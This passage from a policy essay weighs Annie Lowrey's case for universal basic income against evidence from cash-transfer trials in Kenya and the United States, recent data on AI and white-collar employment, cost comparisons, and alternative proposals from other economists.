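She did not expect Congress to pass any of this soon. She told Spotlight on Poverty that people should not "watch for UBI" in the United States because it was not politically possible. She thought an expanded EITC or a universal child grant was more likely, and noted that the conservative senators Marco Rubio and Mike Lee supported child tax credits. Her book also proposes turning food stamps and housing vouchers into cash, and ending work requirements and limits on recipients' savings. The EITC fits oddly with these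 proposals because it pays only people with earnings, so it gives nobody the power to refuse a job.

Congress enacted something close to the child grant in 2021, when it paid most parents $250 or $300 a month per child for half a year. The Census Bureau's broader measure of child poverty fell to 5.2 percent that year, with help from pandemic stimulus cheques, and rose to 12.4 percent in 2022 after the payments ended. In July 2025, however, a new law extended work requirements in the food stamp programme and introduced them for many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

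### What happened when people received the money

When Lowrey visited the Kenyan pilot village in 2016, the residents had just received their first payments. The full trial began in 2018, and *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports its two-year results. Two of the five researchers, Faye and Niehaus, are directors of GiveDirectly.

They randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult receives about $22 a month for twelve years. In another 80, adults received the same monthly amount for two years. In 71, each adult received about $500 at the start. The remaining 100 villages received nothing. The researchers surveyed people in late 2019 and early 2020, by which time all three paid groups had received similar sums.

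The villages with the twelve-year promise had 25 percent more businesses outside farming than the villages without payments, and those businesses' sales minus costs had nearly doubled. Households spent 5 percent more, with almost all of the increase going to food, and reported much less depression. Total hours of work did not change, but people spent fewer hours working for wages on other people's farms and more in their own businesses.

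Wages rose too, and so did the lowest wage villagers said they would accept for work on a public project. This is roughly what Lowrey's bargaining argument predicts when a whole community receives cash. But the payments also gave everyone more to spend in the new shops, and outside workers seem to have taken the farm jobs villagers left, so this isn't a clean test of her argument.

The results are less favourable to a permanent income. OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reports that people who received the lump sum did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them. In the paper itself, the differences in business results between the lump sum and the twelve-year income are too uncertain to show which did better. But twelve years of payments come to nearly $3,300 per adult, more than six times the lump sum, so similar business results would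 favour the lump sum as the cheaper option. The monthly income did more for people's mental health, however.

*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found that recipients had lost the extra income from their new businesses, though they were still somewhat less hungry and depressed than other villagers. The twelve-year payments run until 2030. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) gives newer Kenyan figures only for a separate lump-sum programme, whose recipients were spending about 12 percent more than similar households up to seven years later.

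In 2017, Lowrey wrote that the effect of a universal income on workers in rich countries would "remain a mystery until someone tries it out". The study that Altman advertised for in 2016 has since tested part of the idea. His backing helped the non-profit OpenResearch pay 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison.

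The latest version of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), from January 2026, finds that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labour market than the comparison group. They worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The estimated fall in participation has grown as the researchers have revised their analysis. It was 2.0 points in 2024 and 3.9 in September 2025.

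Not counting the payments, recipients' income fell by about $1,800 a year. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they gave up roughly 16 cents of other income for each extra dollar. That seems to fit Lowrey's prediction of a "real" but "pretty modest" effect on work. *Basic Income and the Dynamics of Employment and Human Capital* (García, Warren and Watson, 2025) found a more dramatic pattern in a poor, non-urban part of the United States. Six months after the study began, employment among recipients was 58 percent lower than in the comparison group. Nine months later the gap had closed, apparently because people had taken time off, dealt with health problems and gone back to work.

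The OpenResearch trial is discouraging for the claim about bad jobs. The 2024 version of the paper reports no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out even small gains. A thousand people across two states are too few to make employers compete for workers, so the trial is weak evidence about the wages a national UBI would produce. But Lowrey's mechanism starts with a person who has some money to fall back on holding out for a better job, and that effect should have shown up even in a small trial.

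Recipients in both the Kenyan and American trials could still earn money. The Kenyans had farms and could open shops, and most of the Americans added the cash to a wage. If machines had taken most of the jobs, an American on $1,000 a month might have no other income, and whether the money discouraged her from working would hardly matter. Donors also paid for both trials, so neither tested the taxes that a national scheme would need, let alone how to raise them from a population without wages. Such job losses would weaken the bargaining argument most, because an employer who can replace a worker with a machine has no reason to improve his offer when she threatens to leave.

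## How has generative AI changed what she says?

Lowrey wrote three articles for *The Atlantic* about AI and office work between January 2023 and February 2026. She did not mention a UBI in the first. In the second, she wanted one in place before AI could worsen inequality. In the third, she considered what mass joblessness among office workers would be like and concluded that living on a UBI would be a miserable outcome.

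### Two articles from 2023

Lowrey published *How ChatGPT Will Destabilize White-Collar Work* two months after OpenAI released the chatbot. Prevención Integral (2023), a Spanish website on workplace safety, reposted it that March. The article opens with a forecast that AI will probably begin to reduce employment for college-educated workers within five years. ChatGPT wrote this forecast, though it could easily be quoted as Lowrey's. She explains in the next paragraph that she had asked the chatbot for five sentences in the style of *The Atlantic*.

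Lowrey herself thought nobody could yet know whether AI would be more like an automated machine tool, which lets a factory make more with fewer people, or like the smartphone, which changed daily life without doing much for productivity. Even important inventions can take a long time to raise productivity. Computers went on sale in the early 1950s but did not show up in the productivity figures until the late 1990s.

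Lowrey did think AI was different from earlier software. David Autor, who had complained in 2016 that people exaggerated the threat from machines, told her that older programs followed steps worked out in advance, whereas ChatGPT could improvise. In 2017 she had said the jobs at risk were those that could be broken down into discrete, repeatable tasks. If software can improvise, it is no longer limited to such tasks.

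But Autor also expected AI to help people use their expertise and specialise more. He worried most about a sudden change in the skills employers wanted, which could put thousands of call-centre or marketing workers out of a job. To show how hard such predictions are, Lowrey recalled "the freak-out several years ago" over truck drivers, without mentioning that her own book opens with it. She also reassured herself that ChatGPT could not find historical documents or judge the quality of a study, but AI systems now do both.

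By May 2023 she wanted the government to act. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic calls for UBI to preempt AI-induced inequality* (2023) summarises her second article, in which Autor warned that AI could reduce employment in the "middle tier of white-collar jobs". Acting in advance makes sense when nobody can check the forecast, because people who lose their jobs without warning can't wait for Congress to design a programme. But paying everyone for years before any such losses occurred would be very expensive. A law that started payments automatically once unemployment passed a certain level would give much of the same protection for less money.

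Lowrey also cited "New Frontiers", a working paper by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, who found that most Americans now work in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence against the idea that the economy runs out of work. But they also found that since 1980 new kinds of work have appeared mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services, with much less in the middle. Their research therefore supports concern about inequality more than concern about joblessness, and the MIT summary emphasises inequality.

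### The worst case, step by step

In "The Worst-Case Future for White-Collar Workers," published in February 2026, Lowrey imagines companies replacing large numbers of office workers with AI and traces the consequences.

In Lowrey's scenario, the unemployment would be structural, meaning it would last because employers no longer needed the workers' skills. In an ordinary recession, companies lay people off because customers buy less, and hire again when spending recovers. The government can speed up the recovery by cutting interest rates or sending out cheques. Those measures wouldn't restore hiring in her scenario, because a company with more orders could meet them with more software.

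MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI* reports that a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has the same concern. Another governor, Christopher Waller, thought a report on the subject had overstated the likely effect on jobs. Lowrey's inference is probably a little too strong, because people who receive a cheque also spend it on restaurants, building work and care, which still need workers. Stimulus could create jobs, but a redundant accountant might earn far less in one of them.

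The accountant would first claim unemployment benefits. Each state sets its own maximum, from $235 a week in Mississippi to more than $1,000 in Massachusetts. In a state with a maximum of $550 a week, someone who used to earn $90,000 a year would receive less than a third of her old salary. Most states stop paying after 26 weeks.

The American Action Forum's *AI and the Policy Apocalypse* dismisses the fear that layoffs will overwhelm the benefit system. The conservative think tank does not expect AI to match April 2020, when 20 million Americans lost their jobs and the unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points. That is a good answer to worries about the number of claims, but it doesn't address Lowrey's scenario, in which the problem is how long people stay out of work. Most people who lost jobs that month were waiting for their employers to reopen, and Congress added $600 a week to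 their benefits while they waited.

Next, the former office workers cut their spending and struggle to pay their mortgages, and house prices fall. Mark Zandi of Moody's estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for nearly half of consumer spending. If many of them stopped eating out and renovating their kitchens, waiters and builders would lose work too, even though no machine had replaced them.

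Lowrey points out that retraining, the usual remedy, has a poor record. A large federal evaluation in the 2010s found that giving job seekers access to government-funded training had not raised their earnings two and a half years later. Some programmes that train people for a particular local industry have done better. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations over the next decade. Only about one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

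The McKinsey report gives less support to the rest of the scenario. Its researchers think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. They also expect more than 70 percent of the job losses to fall on the lower-paid two fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Those affected would typically be clerks or shop assistants rather than lawyers with large mortgages.

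### Has it started?

Lowrey ends the article by doubting that any of this will happen. Evidence since then suggests she was right not to predict a collapse, but there are signs of trouble for people trying to get their first office job.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

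These numbers are much smaller than those in Lowrey's worst case. The fall since 2023 is about 2 percent. Even if each of the 1.5 million missing jobs meant one more person looking for work, the unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher. AI may not be the only cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. In April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release, few companies could have replaced many people with it.

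The researchers found that companies were holding back on hiring rather than laying people off. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use a lot of AI, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI is involved. According to Jacobin's *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), Stanford economists found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16 percent in just over a year. In the 2025 version of their study, employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The economists also compared workers within the same companies, which makes general economic pressure, such as higher interest rates, a less likely explanation. Beginners tend to do the routine parts of office work, so it makes sense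 that they would be affected first.

By the test Lowrey proposed in 2018, machines are not yet replacing workers on a large scale. The test required output, productivity and unemployment all to rise. Productivity has improved since then, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was about 2 percent higher than a year earlier, roughly twice the usual pace of the 2010s. But unemployment was only about 4.4 percent at the end of 2025, and in November 2026 Irwin and Brown were still describing slower hiring rather than rising unemployment.

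However, that test is not good at detecting a shortage of first jobs, because a graduate who goes back to university or takes a job in a café is not unemployed. The Burning Glass Institute has separately followed more than 10 million careers and found that starting in a job below one's qualifications can affect pay and career progress for years. So the damage could last even if the unemployment rate hardly changes.

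### "A dystopian outcome"

If the worst case happened, Lowrey thinks a UBI would be "a dystopian outcome, not a utopian one", because $1,500 a month would be too little, the people who had to pay the taxes would fight them, most people value work, and power would be concentrated among very few people.

A payment of $1,500 a month is too little for the people she has in mind. Someone who used to earn $7,500 a month would have to live on a fifth of that. The New Republic reports that a founder of Mechanize promises a "high living standard" to people who lose their jobs, and this is far below it. The payment would replace half the income of a clerk who used to earn $3,000 a month, so it looks better if McKinsey is right about who will lose their jobs.

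A UBI of $18,000 a year would still be extremely expensive. The United States has about 270 million adults, so it would cost about $4.9 trillion a year, nearly all of the roughly $5.2 trillion in revenue the federal government collected in 2025. The table compares this with the cost of a UBI of $5,000 a month, which is close to the typical full-time wage, and with the cost of paying the same $5,000 only to people who have lost their jobs, assuming that one worker in ten has.

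| | People paid | Monthly payment | Gross cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI, Lowrey's figure | 270 million | $1,500 | $4.9 trillion |
| UBI at a typical wage | 270 million | $5,000 | $16.2 trillion |
| Payment to displaced workers only | 17 million | $5,000 | $1.0 trillion |

These are gross figures, and people who kept good jobs would pay much of a UBI back in tax. Even so, the comparison counts against the universal payment, because the government could give displaced workers more than three times as much for about a fifth of the gross cost. A UBI at a typical wage would take more than half of what the economy now produces, so it would be possible only if AI made the country far richer.

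Lowrey is also right to expect a fight over taxes. The top tenth of earners pay about 70 percent of federal income tax, mostly on their salaries. If AI replaced many of those workers, the government would have to raise far more from profits and from the owners of AI companies, who would have a great deal of money to spend on resisting.

None of this shows that the payment itself does the harm. If the same jobs were lost without a UBI, the former office worker would have nothing a month instead of $1,500. She would miss her work just as much, and the same few people would own the machines. All the harms Lowrey describes would remain, and most would be worse. Her argument shows that a country that needed a UBI for this reason would be badly off, but that is no reason for the country to refuse one.

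In *The Future of Work in the AI Era*, the law professor Eric Posner argues that no policy could fully protect people from the alienation that sudden, widespread job losses would cause, according to a summary by Project Syndicate, which published the essay. This is a more careful version of Lowrey's point about work, because Posner attributes the harm to the loss of a career and not to the cash that can't replace it.

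A UBI could make things worse if it stopped people from finding new jobs. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) makes this objection from the libertarian right, arguing that people will need time to move into new work and that generous unconditional payments lead some to stop working altogether. Recipients in the American trials did work somewhat less. But the objection assumes that new jobs will exist, and in Lowrey's worst case they mostly don't. It is a reason to be wary of a UBI in a milder transition like the one McKinsey expects.

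Lowrey has changed her mind less than it seems. In 2018 she wanted $1,000 a month added to people's wages, partly so that they could turn down bad jobs. In the 2026 scenario the payment replaces wages and there are no jobs to turn down, so she can dread that outcome and still consistently favour her 2018 proposal.

### Jobs, benefits or cash

Three other writers addressed the same problem in 2026. None was replying to Lowrey, but their proposals are relevant to different parts of her argument.

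Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, republished his essay "Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state" in September. He treats labor-saving technology as a question about the welfare state, which usefully corrects Lowrey's gloom. If a country can produce as much as before with less work, it still has as much to share out, and whether people become poor depends on how it shares it. Bruenig has also long proposed a social wealth fund, through which the state would own company shares on everyone's behalf and pay out a dividend. This would answer Lowrey's fear about power better than a tax-funded UBI, because the public would own part of the companies making the money.

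Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, wants the government to keep people in work. In "On AI: It's Full Employment, Stupid!", the November essay that Irwin and Brown summarise, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. He argues that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Lowrey hoped in 2018 that a UBI would give workers the same power. Sperling's plan is more plausible when employers need fewer people, because $1,500 a month doesn't give workers more jobs to choose from.

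Sperling's longer article in Democracy Journal, *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, calls for a "people with purpose preference" in national policy and rejects both a UBI and schemes modelled on Alaska's oil dividend. He takes the value of work as seriously as Lowrey does but, unlike her, proposes a policy to act on it. Paying 17 million people $60,000 a year to teach and care for others would cost about $1 trillion in wages, the same as paying them to do nothing, and the country would gain their work. But somebody would have to train and manage them, and many former programmers would make poor carers. At that scale, Lowrey's old worry about running a jobs guarantee is serious.

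In May the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards called a universal basic income "both deeply conservative and profoundly inadequate" in *AI anxiety won't be eased by universal basic income*. She objects that Altman and other AI executives treat mass unemployment as inevitable and then offer people money to put up with it. She would instead build a new unemployment programme, strengthen unions and guarantee sick pay, family leave and childcare. Losing a good job is frightening, she argues, partly because the other jobs are so bad. On average, the top tenth of workers earn about $250,000 a year and everyone else about $45,000. That ratio is almost six to one, up from three to one in 1950.

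Edwards's position is close to the one Lowrey took in "Crummy Jobs". Edwards thinks the AI forecasts will probably turn out to be wrong, and her remedies would be useful even if they do. Platformer's interview with her, *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, describes her as unworried that AI will create a class of permanently idle Americans. A better unemployment programme would also fix the weakest point in Lowrey's scenario, the low maximum benefit in many states and the cut-off after six months, and would cost far less than a UBI.

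It might not help the people AI seems to be hurting first. Americans generally need to have worked to qualify for unemployment benefits, so a graduate whom nobody hires can't claim them. BIEN's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) gives the examples of a junior lawyer who never gets a first job and a designer who loses contracts without counting as unemployed. A UBI would reach both without an official having to decide how AI had affected their careers. Edwards's programme could cover the young lawyer if it also paid people looking for their first job, but the designer, who still has some work, would be much harder to identify.
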